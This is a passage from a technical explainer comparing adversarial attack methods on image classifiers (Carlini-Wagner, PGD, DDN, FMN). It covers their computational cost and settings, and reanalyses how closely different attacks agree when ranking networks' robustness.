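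An ordinary binary search needs an upper limit, and nobody knows one for $c$ in advance. Carlini and Wagner use a modified binary search for their L2 attack. For their attacks in other norms, they start with a tiny $c$ and double it until the attack succeeds. Another way is to multiply $c$ by ten after each failure until the first success, and then to keep trying the midpoint between the largest value that failed and the smallest that worked. On the two-pixel classifier, nine runs of the attack would go like this:

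| Run | $c$ | Length of change | Remaining margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 1.99 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1.88 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.2125 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.39 | 0.05 | fails |
| 9 | 0.184 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |

For the classifier whose logits are ten times larger, the same nine runs end at $c = 0.017$ and also return 0.4. So the search corrects for the scale of the logits, but it repeats the whole attack for every value of $c$ it tries.

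### Counting the gradient steps

The maximum cost of CW is the number of values of $c$ times the number of optimiser steps for each. When Carlini and Wagner compared their seven candidate functions, they used 20 values and 10,000 Adam steps for each, or 200,000 steps in all. Rony and colleagues used 9 × 10,000 and attribute these settings to Carlini and Wagner. Software libraries differ much more:

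| Attack | Source of the settings | Runs × steps | Maximum steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW | Original comparison of functions | 20 × 10,000 | 200,000 |
| CW | Foolbox | 9 × 10,000 | 90,000 |
| CW | Perceptron and MindSpore | 5 × 1,000 | 5,000 |
| CW | Torchattacks | 1 × 50 | 50 |
| PGD with a search over the radius | Foolbox, older version | 20 × 40 | 800 |
| L2 PGD | Foolbox | 1 × 50 | 50 |
| L-infinity PGD | Foolbox | 1 × 40 | 40 |

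The lighter settings of 5 × 1,000 are the defaults in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark's *carlini wagner* module and in MindSpore's *carlini_wagner*. Torchattacks, a library for PyTorch, runs the attack once with a fixed $c$. Because defaults differ between libraries, two papers that both use "CW with default settings" may differ in computation by a factor of 1,800.

Most of the 10,000 steps bring little improvement. Carlini and Wagner report that Adam came within 5% of the best result after 1,000 steps in 92% of cases, and that they ran the other 9,000 for completeness. They also suggest starting from several random points near the original picture to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution, though each extra starting point adds another full run.

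Comparing 90,000 steps with the 50 of a single PGD run exaggerates the difference, because measuring a distance with PGD also requires a search over the radius. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, which documents an older version of the library, describes a PGD attack that includes this search. It tries 20 radii by default and scales the step size with the radius, so 40 steps are enough to cross a ball of any size. The total is 800 steps, about 110 times fewer than Foolbox's maximum for CW.

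Carlini and Wagner give a smaller ratio, estimating that their attacks were about ten times slower than the basic iterative method with its search over the radius. They declined to publish exact times because they had written only some of the attacks to process hundreds of pictures at once.

Both attacks run one search inside another, so most of the difference in the table comes from the inner search. PGD only has to find a point across the decision boundary within the ball, while CW has to converge to a point where the loss term that pushes the input across the boundary balances the term that keeps it close to the original. Rony and colleagues note that methods with a penalty term like CW's typically converge slowly.

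### Stopping early and fixing c

Many CW implementations periodically check whether the search is still making progress and stop if it isn't. MindSpore's version checks after every 5% of the steps. With early stopping, Rony and colleagues' CW attack used far fewer than the maximum of 90,000 gradients, averaging 54,007 on MNIST, 36,009 on CIFAR-10 and 21,309 on ImageNet.

The stopping rule can affect the distances that CW finds. Foolbox's documentation describes a rule that ends a run at the first adversarial example. This does no harm to PGD with a fixed radius, where only success counts. But a CW run that stopped there would skip the steps that move the picture back towards the original, so the distance would be too large. Torchattacks sums the loss over all the pictures in a batch and stops if the total has risen since the last check, so the number of steps each picture gets can depend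 on the others in the batch.

Torchattacks saves far more time by leaving out the search for $c$, and a comment in the code gives the search's running time as the reason. Its default of $c = 1$ is reasonable for the MNIST network that Carlini and Wagner tested but too small for images that need a $c$ of 32. When the attack fails, Torchattacks returns the original image. If a tester averages the distances between original and returned images without removing failures, each failure counts as 0 and lowers the network's robustness score, even though the network resisted the attack.

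Rony and colleagues tested how well CW works with a fixed $c$. For each dataset, they tried seven values of $c$ and five learning rates, then used the best combination for an attack of 100 steps. On MNIST, this attack found some wrong label for 99.4% of the pictures. It succeeded in 87% of attacks with a given target class, but in only 32% when the target was the hardest class for each picture. Splitting the 100 steps between four values of $c$ raised the success rate for the hardest class to 70%. These results fit the formula, since a more distant target needs a larger $c$.

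The short attack also found larger changes. For untargeted attacks, its mean distance was 14% above that of the full CW attack on MNIST, 12% on CIFAR-10 and 110% on ImageNet.

### An attack without the constant

Rony and colleagues proposed an attack that needs no $c$, decoupled direction and norm (DDN). It takes PGD-like steps but changes the radius after every step, so it doesn't have to finish a whole run before trying another radius. It starts with a radius $\epsilon$ of 1 and repeats these steps:

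1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss and move the picture a distance $\alpha$ along it.
2. If the picture before this move was already adversarial, multiply $\epsilon$ by $1 - \gamma$. Otherwise, multiply it by $1 + \gamma$.
3. Stretch or shrink the total change so that its L2 length is exactly $\epsilon$.
4. Clip the pixel values to the valid range and round them to the 256 levels of a digital picture.

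The attack returns the closest adversarial example it found. The step size $\alpha$ falls from 1 to 0.01 over the run, and $\gamma$ is 0.05. Rony and colleagues chose this $\gamma$ so that 100 consecutive reductions would shrink the radius to about 0.006, small enough to find a change of one brightness level in a single pixel value.

On the two-pixel classifier, the radius first grows to 1.05, well past the boundary. It then shrinks by 5% at each step until it reaches 0.396 at step 20, where the label is correct again. After that it moves back and forth across the boundary. Each pair of one increase and one decrease multiplies the radius by $1.05 \times 0.95 = 0.9975$, so the successful lengths slowly approach 0.4. Without the rounding, the best length by step 51 is 0.401.

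Like PGD, DDN does not use the length of the gradient, and it adjusts its radius based only on whether the network misclassifies the current input. Multiplying the logits by ten therefore leaves the search unchanged when there are two classes, unless the gradient rounds to zero. With more classes, larger logits change how much each wrong class contributes to the cross-entropy gradient, which can change the direction of the steps.

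Rony and colleagues compared DDN with CW on 1,000 pictures from each dataset, using untargeted attacks on ordinary networks. They ran the attacks on one NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. The table gives the mean L2 distance of the successful attacks, the average number of gradients, and the time for all 1,000 pictures.

| Dataset | Attack | Mean distance | Gradients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
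| MNIST | CW, 1 × 100 | 1.592 | 100 | 1.7 seconds |
| | CW, 9 × 10,000 | 1.396 | 54,007 | 14 minutes |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 1.456 | 100 | 1.5 seconds |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.424 | 1,000 | 15 seconds |
| CIFAR-10 | CW, 1 × 100 | 0.173 | 91 | 4.6 seconds |
| | CW, 9 × 10,000 | 0.154 | 36,009 | 30 minutes |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 0.150 | 100 | 4.7 seconds |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.148 | 1,000 | 48 seconds |
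| ImageNet | CW, 1 × 100 | 0.986 | 48 | 4.8 minutes |
| | CW, 9 × 10,000 | 0.469 | 21,309 | 35.5 hours |
| | DDN, 100 steps | 0.383 | 100 | 9.9 minutes |
| | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.362 | 1,000 | 1.6 hours |

CW takes longer almost entirely because it uses more gradients. On ImageNet, one gradient for all 1,000 pictures took about 6 seconds with either attack. The full CW attack took 35.5 hours per network, so running it on 100 such networks would take nearly five months on this graphics card, compared with less than a day for DDN with 100 steps.

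With 100 steps, DDN came within 5% of the full CW attack on MNIST and found slightly smaller changes on CIFAR-10. Its lead on ImageNet is less certain, because the CW attack in the table may be weaker than the original. Rony and colleagues attacked Inception v3, for which Carlini and Wagner had reported a mean untargeted distance of 0.32, lower than any ImageNet distance in the table. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because Carlini and Wagner used different images and approximated the untargeted attack by trying 100 target classes for each image.

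### The fast minimum-norm attack

*Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) develops DDN further. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) also adjusts the radius at every step, but it estimates the radius from the logits until it has found an adversarial example. Let $m$ be the current margin between the correct class and the strongest other class, and $g$ its gradient. FMN sets the radius to

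$$\epsilon = \|\delta\| + \frac{m}{\|g\|_*}.$$

The fraction is the remaining distance to the boundary if the margin keeps falling at its current rate. For L2 attacks, $\|g\|_*$ is the ordinary length of the gradient. For L-infinity attacks, it is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. On the two-pixel classifier, the first estimate is $2/5 = 0.4$ in L2 and $2/7$, or about 0.29, in L-infinity, and both match the true distances. Multiplying the logits by ten multiplies both $m$ and $g$ by ten, so the estimate stays the same.

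Once FMN has found an adversarial example, it shrinks the radius after each success and enlarges it after each failure, as DDN does, but its adjustments get smaller during the run, so the radius swings less around the boundary. FMN also uses the logit difference instead of cross-entropy, and shortens the total change only when it exceeds the radius. DDN always rescales the change to the full radius, which works poorly in norms other than L2. FMN works in L-infinity, L2 and two norms that favour changes to few pixels.

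The FMN experiments also show how much CW depends on its settings. CW tried nine values of $c$ in each run, with up to 250 steps per value, and the runs differed in step size and in the starting value of $c$. The table compares the median L2 distances from the best settings for each picture with those from one setting for the whole dataset.

| Network | CW, best per picture | CW, one setting | DDN, best per picture | DDN, one setting | FMN, best per picture | FMN, one setting |
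|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.49 | 1.63 | 1.46 | 1.47 | 1.41 | 1.61 |
| MNIST, trained against L-infinity attacks | 4.22 | 5.15 | 1.71 | 2.01 | 1.23 | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity attacks with extra data | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L2 attacks | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

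Using one setting raised the CW distances on the three CIFAR-10 networks by 28%, 35% and 9%, compared with at most 5% for DDN and 10% for FMN. With one setting, CW ranked the network trained with extra data just ahead of the one trained against L2 attacks, 1.00 to 0.99. In every other column, the network trained against L2 attacks leads clearly. A search over nine values of $c$ therefore does not guarantee a reliable CW score if each run is short.

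More steps can greatly reduce the distance CW finds on difficult networks. For the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks, CW found a median distance of 4.22 in the FMN experiments, even with the best settings for each picture. Rony and colleagues allowed up to 90,000 steps and found 2.11 for a network from the same group. The two teams used different implementations, so the number of steps may not explain the whole difference. Even 2.11 is well above FMN's 1.23.

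On easier networks, CW needs far fewer steps than the usual settings allow. The FMN experiments counted how many runs of the network each attack needed to come within 10% of the distance it reached after 1,000 runs. CW needed between 33 and 67 on the three CIFAR-10 networks, and FMN between 7 and 28. But on the MNIST network trained against L-infinity attacks, CW needed 799 and FMN 94. These counts leave out the work of trying different settings for each picture, including, for CW, finding a good starting value for $c$.

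FMN also did slightly better than PGD at a fixed radius. Both attacks were tested on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and could run the network 1,000 times per picture. At an L2 radius of 0.15, FMN fooled a ResNet-18 network on 65.8% of the pictures and PGD on 61.7%. For a VGG-16 network, the rates were 66.2% and 61.4%.

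## What did the comparison of 100 ImageNet networks find?

Linsley and colleagues ran L2 PGD and the CW attack on 100 ImageNet networks and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.71 between the minimum distances the two attacks found. The rankings are similar, but under a common model of how such scores vary, the attacks would disagree about which network is more robust in roughly one pair out of four. The comparison fills one paragraph of an appendix, so its value depends on what the 0.71 measures and what else could have produced it.

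### The survey behind the comparison

The CW experiment was a check on a larger survey by Linsley and colleagues, who used L2 PGD to test whether networks have become harder to fool as their ImageNet accuracy has improved. The networks came from TIMM, a public library of image classifiers. The appendix lists 121 convolutional networks, 121 vision transformers and 21 hybrids, 263 in all, although the survey's stated total is 283. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, while a vision transformer cuts it into patches and learns how much each patch should influence the others.

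Linsley and colleagues gave each network two scores. The first is the mean minimum distance, which they call perturbation tolerance. The second, adversarial alignment, measures how closely the pixels an attack changes match the parts of the picture that people find useful for recognising the object. The maps of those parts come from ClickMe, a dataset of human annotations for ImageNet pictures.

More accurate networks tolerated larger changes but had lower alignment, with a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and alignment. For example, a giant version of EVA had the highest accuracy and tolerance of the six large transformers examined in the appendix, but its alignment was negative because the attack mostly changed the background. Linsley and colleagues report both high tolerance and high alignment in 14 networks they trained with the neural harmonizer, a method that pushes a network to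 rely on the same parts of a picture as people do.

These results all depend on a very short PGD attack, which takes three steps at each radius of a binary search from 0.001 to 10. The search stops when the remaining interval is narrower than a threshold. A last PGD run at the upper end of that interval produces the final change to the picture, and the network's score is the mean L2 length of these changes. With a threshold of 0.01, for example, this procedure would need 33 gradients per picture, compared with an average of 21,309 for the full CW attack that Rony and colleagues ran on ImageNet.

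Linsley and colleagues chose PGD partly because it is fast and partly because they accept Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about first-order attacks. The evidence for that conjecture came from runs long enough for the loss to level off, so it doesn't cover an attack that stops after three steps.

### The CW experiment

For the check, Linsley and colleagues used 50 convolutional networks, 50 vision transformers and 100 of the survey's 1,000 pictures. They report a rho of 0.71 for tolerance and 0.87 for alignment, both with a p-value below 0.001. These p-values are strong evidence that the rankings are related, but not that they agree closely, because with 100 networks any rho above about 0.32 would give a p-value that low.

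The scale is small because CW is slow. At the speed Rony and colleagues measured, a full CW attack on even 100 pictures would take 15 days for 100 networks, and longer if many were large transformers.

Linsley and colleagues have released code for the project, but their description of the CW experiment does not give the number of steps, the values of $c$ or the software library. Default settings differ so much between libraries that their CW attack could have been very weak or very thorough. If they used a fixed $c$, the scale of each network's logits could also have affected the ranking.

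ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists one published version of the study, a 2025 workshop paper retitled *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*. Feng, Linsley and colleagues again find that tolerance rises with accuracy while alignment falls. They also report that adversarial training and the harmonizer both improve the two scores, but only the harmonized networks keep their accuracy on ImageNet. The abstract doesn't mention the CW attack, so the evidence for the 0.71 is still the 2023 appendix.

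### What does the 0.71 correlate?

The appendix is unclear about what the 0.71 measures. Linsley and colleagues write that CW gave "a similar pattern of results" to L2 PGD, followed by the 0.71 in brackets. It could be the correlation between PGD distances and CW distances. But the main pattern in the survey is that distance rises with accuracy, so it could also be the correlation between CW distance and accuracy.

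The L-infinity result has the same problem. In the text, 0.72 is the correlation between L2 and L-infinity distances under PGD, but the figure cited for it has a caption about L-infinity distance rising with ImageNet accuracy.

The correlations reported for the CW experiment probably compare CW results with PGD results. Linsley and colleagues say they wanted to know whether the two correlate, and their caption for the figure showing the 0.71 describes a comparison of the two attacks on perturbation tolerance. The alignment result is even better evidence. Under PGD, the correlation between accuracy and alignment was −0.53. If the 0.87 were also a correlation with accuracy, CW would have reversed that trend, and nobody would call that a similar pattern. So the 0.87 almost certainly compares the two attacks, and the 0.71 probably does too, because it is reported in the same sentence.

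The choice of interpretation matters because two scores can both correlate with accuracy without correlating with each other. If PGD distance and CW distance each had a rank correlation of 0.71 with accuracy, their rank correlation with each other could be anywhere from about 0 to 1.

If the 0.72 for L-infinity also compares two sets of distances, as stated in the text, then switching from PGD to CW within L2 changed the ranking about as much as switching from L2 to L-infinity with the same attack. But the two correlations may come from different numbers of networks and images, so their similarity could be a coincidence.

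### How many pairs change order?

Linsley and colleagues publish neither a confidence interval nor Kendall's tau, but both can be estimated from rho and the number of networks. For the interval, a standard approximation transforms rho to $z = \mathrm{artanh}(0.71) = 0.887$, which has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 0.71^2/2}{100 - 3}} = 0.114.$$

Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and transforming back gives a 95% interval from 0.58 to 0.80.

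Tau requires an assumption about how the scores vary. Under a bivariate normal model, in which the two sets of scores follow bell curves and have a linear relationship (possibly after stretching the scales), the formulas are

$$r = 2 \sin\left(\frac{\pi \cdot \text{rho}}{6}\right), \qquad \text{tau} = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin(r).$$

A rho of 0.71 gives an $r$ of 0.727 and a tau of 0.52. The attacks would then put 24% of pairs in opposite order, or about 1,190 of the 4,950 pairs among 100 networks. The same calculations for alignment show closer agreement:

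| Score | Rho between PGD and CW | 95% interval | Estimated tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum distance | 0.71 | 0.58 to 0.80 | 0.52 | 24% |
| Alignment with human maps | 0.87 | 0.80 to 0.92 | 0.68 | 16% |

At the two ends of the interval for distance, the share of reversed pairs would be 30% and 20%.

These intervals are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 100 networks were independent, and many are closely related. Of the 121 transformers in the survey, 28 are versions of XCiT, 24 of DeiT and 22 of Swin. A random choice of 50 would include about 31 from these three families. If the 100 networks carried as much information as 40 independent ones, the interval for distance would run from 0.48 to 0.85.

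Reversals are much more common between networks with similar scores. The normal model gives the following chances that CW reverses the order of two networks, depending on their ranks under PGD:

| Ranks under PGD | Chance that CW reverses the order |
|---|---|
| 40th and 50th | 43% |
| 31st and 50th | 35% |
| 16th and 50th | 23% |
| 16th and 84th | 7% |

The PGD ranking would thus predict the CW order fairly reliably for networks near opposite ends of the list, but little better than chance for networks ten places apart in the middle. The network ranked first under PGD would typically come fourth or fifth under CW, with roughly a one in six chance of finishing outside the top 15. Anyone looking for the network ranked first under CW would therefore have to run CW on many of the top networks under PGD.

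### What could have raised the correlation?

A difference between convolutional networks and transformers could produce most of the 0.71 by itself. Suppose that every transformer outranked every convolutional network under both attacks, and that the order within each group was random. The average ranks of the two groups would be 25.5 and 75.5, each 25 places from the overall average of 50.5. The ranks from 1 to 100 have a variance of $(100^2 - 1)/12 = 833.25$, so the expected correlation would be

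$$\text{rho} = \frac{25^2}{833.25} = 0.75.$$

That is slightly higher than the correlation Linsley and colleagues found. About a quarter of all pairs would still change order, as in the normal model, but only when both networks were of the same kind. A researcher who used PGD to choose among transformers would learn nothing about how CW would rank them.

Such a complete separation is unlikely. The survey's transformers include small ones such as MobileViT, and its convolutional networks include strong recent designs such as ConvNeXt. But Linsley and colleagues do report that large transformers had especially high tolerance, so a partial separation is plausible. Let $g$ be the gap between the two group averages, in units of the standard deviation within a group, and assume the same gap under both attacks. If 0.71 is treated as an ordinary linear correlation, the correlation within each group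 has to be

$$w = 0.71 - 0.29 \cdot \frac{g^2}{4}.$$

| Gap between the groups ($g$) | Correlation within each group ($w$) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.06 |

A gap of three standard deviations between the groups would explain nearly all of the combined correlation, while a gap of one would explain very little. A group difference could also make the combined correlation lower than the correlation within each group, if transformers looked less robust relative to convolutional networks under CW than under PGD. Calculating rho separately for the 50 networks of each kind would show which is the case, without running more attacks.

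The alignment result is harder to explain this way. If the two groups were completely separate and the order within each were random, rho would be about 0.75, well below 0.87. The two attacks' rankings must therefore also partly match within the groups, though differences between families such as XCiT and Swin could account for some of that match.

Even if the networks don't form distinct groups, the correlation depends on how varied they are. The survey ranges from VGG, a 2014 design, to giant transformers with accuracies above 86%. Differences that large are easy to detect with either attack. Under the normal model, if the networks' PGD scores were spread only half as widely, rho would fall from 0.71 to about 0.45. The result is therefore a poor guide to how well the attacks agree in architecture search, where the candidates tend to resemble each other.

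#### Picture size

Networks in the survey take pictures of different sizes, and larger pictures raise L2 distances under any attack. If a network that classifies pictures of 224 × 224 pixels is given a first step that shrinks pictures of 448 × 448 pixels by averaging each block of four, the combined network is just as hard to fool in any ordinary sense. But to change one value in the small picture, an attacker now has to change four values in the large picture by the same amount. The L2 length of the smallest change doubles, because $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while its L-infinity size stays the same (ignoring the limits on pixel values).

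The giant EVA network takes images of 336 × 336 pixels. A change with the same typical size per pixel is 1.5 times as long in L2 at that size as at 224 × 224. If Linsley and colleagues ran each network at its own image size, as seems likely with ready-made networks, some of the agreement between PGD and CW comes from differences in image size. This part of the agreement is real in that both attacks measure L2 distance correctly, but it isn't evidence that they agree on anything else about a network. Comparing only networks with the same image size would remove this effect.

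#### Mistakes on unchanged pictures

Differences in ordinary accuracy may also have added to the agreement. Linsley and colleagues' published procedure has no step for removing pictures that a network already gets wrong. If they did not remove these pictures beforehand, the binary search would usually count every radius as a success on them and return a distance near 0.001, and CW would also find a distance near 0. A network with 86% accuracy would then score 23% higher under both attacks than one with 70% accuracy, even if the two needed equally large changes on the pictures they get right.

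### What could have lowered the correlation?

With only three steps, PGD may overestimate the distance to the decision boundary more for some networks than for others. When the boundary is curved, the best direction changes along the way, and a longer attack has more chances to adjust. If some networks have more curved boundaries than others, the short attack overestimates their robustness more, and its ranking agrees less with that of a more thorough CW attack.

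It is also unclear from the published description how far the three steps can move the picture. The update that Linsley and colleagues print adds the gradient times a step size, without dividing the gradient by its length. If the code does the same and then only projects back into the ball, three steps barely move the picture for networks with small gradients, and those networks look more robust than they are. But Linsley and colleagues also describe each step as moving the picture to a distance of exactly $\epsilon$ from the original. If so, the first step covers the whole radius whatever the gradient's size, and most of this problem disappears.

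Because the search covers a wide range of radii, one early failure can distort a network's score. The first radius it tries is about 5, so a picture on which PGD fails there scores at least 5. Suppose a network's true distances are all 0.4, similar to what DDN and CW found for Inception v3. One such failure among 100 pictures would raise the mean from 0.40 to about 0.45, enough to move the network past several others with similar scores. These failures should be rare, since a change of length 5 will usually fool an ordinary network.

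The small number of pictures adds noise of its own. If the distances for one network vary with a standard deviation as large as their mean, an average over 100 pictures has a standard error of 10%, compared with about 3% for 1,000 pictures. Noise lowers a correlation when it affects the two scores independently. The usual formula is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_1 R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$, the reliabilities, are the shares of the variation in each score that come from real differences between networks. If both reliabilities were 0.9, a true correlation of 0.79 would appear as 0.71. If both were 0.8, the true correlation would be 0.89.

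The description of the experiment leaves open whether Linsley and colleagues compared CW distances on 100 pictures with PGD distances on the same 100 or on all 1,000, so it is unclear whether the picture noise in the two scores was independent. If they used all 1,000 for PGD, much of the noise in the CW scores was absent from the PGD scores, and the correlation came out too low. If they used the same 100 for both, a network that happened to do well on those pictures would look more robust under both attacks, and some of the noise would have increased the agreement.

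A weak CW attack would also lower the correlation if its error differed between networks. If Linsley and colleagues used settings like the short, fixed-$c$ attack that Rony and colleagues tested, the correlation of 0.71 could understate how well their PGD scores agree with those of a full CW attack.

### Does the survey's main finding also hold under CW?

Linsley and colleagues call the CW comparison "very small-scale" but still conclude that their findings are probably general to adversarial attacks on neural networks. The correlation of 0.71 between the attacks only partly supports that conclusion. It shows that a three-step PGD attack and some version of CW rank a varied set of networks fairly similarly, but the survey's claim is about the relationship between distance and accuracy, which the correlation only loosely constrains for CW. If PGD distance had a rank correlation of 0.8 with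 accuracy, the correlation between CW distance and accuracy could be as low as 0.15. It would probably be much higher, because the attacks would have to disagree in a very particular way about all the networks with large PGD distances to bring it down that far. Correlating the 100 CW scores directly with the networks' accuracies would show whether the relationship holds for CW without relying on PGD.

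## Do other comparisons across networks find the same?

Three other studies ran both the CW attack and an iterative gradient attack on groups of networks, and each found that the attacks gave broadly the same results. It is harder to tell how closely the rankings match. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (Etmann, Lunz and colleagues, 2019) and *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su and colleagues, 2018) plot their scores without calculating a correlation between the attacks. Ning and colleagues show their CW correlations only in a figure. The study by Linsley and colleagues is the only one of the four that states a coefficient for PGD and CW in its text.

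### Two hundred designs from one network

Ning and colleagues sampled 200 random designs that share the weights of one large CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD, the same kind of sample as in their comparison of FGSM and PGD. They scored every design with five attacks that look for the smallest successful change: CW in L2, and the basic iterative method and DeepFool in both L2 and L-infinity. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current picture, moves to the nearest point where that linear version would change its label, and repeats until the actual network's label changes. The team also measured accuracy under FGSM and seven-step PGD, both in L-infinity.

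A design's distance score was its median distance over the validation pictures, counting any picture it misclassified before the attack as 0. CW was so slow that Ning and colleagues ran it on only 500 of the 10,000 pictures. A median over 500 pictures is about $\sqrt{20}$, or 4.5, times as noisy as one over 10,000, which tends to lower CW's correlation with the other scores. This effect is smaller if every design was tested on the same 500 pictures, because an unusually hard selection would then lower every design's CW score.

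The text gives these values of Kendall's tau:

| Scores compared | Tau | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | above 0.8 | under 10% |
| DeepFool in L-infinity and iterative method in L-infinity | 0.724 | 14% |
| DeepFool in L-infinity and iterative method in L2 | 0.644 | 18% |
| Accuracy on unchanged pictures and the distance scores | 0.366 to 0.465 | 27% to 32% |
| Accuracy on unchanged pictures and accuracy under FGSM | 0.324 | 34% |
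| Accuracy on unchanged pictures and accuracy under PGD | 0.282 | 36% |

Two different attacks in the same norm thus rank about one pair of networks in seven in opposite orders, and this rises to more than one in six when the attacks also use different norms. Both figures are lower than the 24% estimated for PGD and CW on the ImageNet networks. But these comparisons used DeepFool instead of CW, with 10,000 pictures for each attack, whereas Linsley and colleagues used 100 for CW.

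For CW itself, the text gives only general patterns. L2 distances agree better with other L2 distances than with L-infinity distances. FGSM and PGD agree better with each other than with the distance scores, and better with L-infinity distances than with L2 distances. CW measures an L2 distance, so its tau with PGD is probably below 0.8, but the text does not show how far below.

Some of the agreement between distance attacks could come from the pictures that score 0. If a design gets 80 of 100 pictures right, its median is roughly the 30th smallest distance among those 80. If it gets 70 right, the median is roughly the 20th smallest among 70. The more accurate design gets the higher score under every attack, even if the pictures it gets right are no harder to attack. Kendall's partial tau estimates how much agreement remains once ordinary accuracy (score 3) is taken out of the comparison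 between scores 1 and 2:

$$\text{tau}_{12 \cdot 3} = \frac{\text{tau}_{12} - \text{tau}_{13}\,\text{tau}_{23}}{\sqrt{(1 - \text{tau}_{13}^2)(1 - \text{tau}_{23}^2)}}.$$

If the tau between the two attacks is 0.724 and each attack's tau with ordinary accuracy is between 0.366 and 0.465, the partial tau between the attacks, controlling for ordinary accuracy, is between 0.65 and 0.68. Differences in ordinary accuracy therefore explain little of the agreement.

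### What sharing weights does to the comparison

Ning and colleagues avoided training 200 separate networks by having the designs share weights, but this makes the designs less independent. Two designs that share many weights probably have similar gradients and similarly curved decision boundaries. An attack that overestimates the robustness of one is then likely to overestimate the other's by about the same amount, which leaves their order unchanged. Separately trained networks can differ more in how hard they are to attack, so the two attacks might agree less on their ranking.

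The designs are also similarly robust, which has the opposite effect and lowers the correlations. The published results don't separate the two effects.

All 200 designs in this comparison also come from a single training run. The large sample gives a precise tau for that run, but another run or training method could give a different tau. The earlier result for FGSM training, where rho fell to 0.085, suggests that the training method matters a lot.

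The scores also depend on the width of the large network. Ning and colleagues compared the distance attacks in a version with 24 initial channels (feature maps in the first layer). There, one design's ordinary and attacked accuracy averaged 0.594, ahead of another's 0.572. In a version with 64 initial channels, the second design led by 0.648 to 0.636. A ranking of the 24-channel designs is therefore not a reliable guide to how the full-size networks built from them would rank, even if every attack produces the same ranking.

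Shared weights also cause a problem with batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network using stored averages. The large network's averages come from many designs, so they fit none of them. Ning and colleagues recalculated the averages for each design from ten batches of pictures, and report that the scores were meaningless without this step.

### Nine separately trained networks

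The same paper has a table of eleven CIFAR-10 networks that do not share weights. Nine of them, three standard architectures and six found by automated search, have both accuracy and distance scores, and all nine were trained against PGD in L-infinity. The table gives their accuracy under FGSM and 100-step PGD at 8/255, and their median L-infinity distances under the basic iterative method and DeepFool. It doesn't include CW, but it can show how well PGD accuracy agrees with distance scores when the weights are separate.

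Ning and colleagues give no correlations for these nine networks, so the values below are calculated from their published scores, using the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties.

| Scores compared | Tau for all nine | Tau without MobileNet-V2 and VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM accuracy and PGD accuracy | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| PGD accuracy and iterative-method distance | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| PGD accuracy and DeepFool distance | 0.69 | 0.45 |
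| Iterative-method distance and DeepFool distance | 0.90 | 0.82 |

With nine networks, each pair that changes order moves tau by about 0.06, so small differences in the table mean little. The second column shows how much tau depends on the choice of networks. It leaves out MobileNet-V2 and VGG-16, the two least robust networks under every attack, which removes 15 of the pairs that are easiest to rank. The tau between PGD accuracy and DeepFool distance then falls from 0.69 to 0.45, although the scores of the other networks are unchanged.

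The 0.84 between PGD and the iterative method comes from about as favourable a comparison as one could expect. The attacks are nearly the same, they use the same norm, and their scores come from nearby points on the robust-accuracy curve. A median distance is the radius at which robust accuracy falls to 50%, and these networks have PGD accuracies between 47.8% and 53.2% at a radius of 0.031. The two networks below 50% are the only two with median distances below 0.031. A median CW distance in L2 has no such built-in link to L-infinity accuracy.

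DeepFool ranks the networks in almost the same order as the iterative method, despite much larger errors. Its median distance is 1% longer than the iterative method's for MobileNet-V2 but 25% longer for MSRobNet-2000-P, one of the most robust networks. Because DeepFool overestimates most on the more robust networks, its errors mainly widen the gaps between networks. The two methods disagree on the order of only one pair, ResNet-18 and RobNet-free, where DeepFool's errors are 17% and 6%.

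Changing the dataset can disturb a ranking more than changing the attack. Ning and colleagues retrained seven of these architectures on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, and on SVHN, a set of house-number images. Tau, again calculated from the published scores, is 0.78 between the PGD rankings on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but only 0.33 between those on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, the PGD ranking of the same seven architectures has a tau of 0.88 with the iterative method's ranking and 0.71 with DeepFool's. For someone choosing an architecture to train on new data, the change of dataset may therefore be a larger source of uncertainty than whether PGD and CW agree on the old data.

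### How well do close relatives of PGD agree?

Even attacks that differ only in the number or size of their steps don't rank networks identically. Tau between scores based on FGSM and on seven-step PGD ranges from 0.83 to 0.90 across the eight widths of the large network that Ning and colleagues trained. These scores again include accuracy on unchanged pictures, which raises the agreement.

In the same comparison, the two attacks partly disagreed about the best designs despite the high correlation. Depending on the width, three or four of the top five designs under FGSM were also in the top five under PGD, and six to nine of the top ten were also in the top ten. FGSM would have been a good way to choose a shortlist from these 200 designs, but not to pick the best one.

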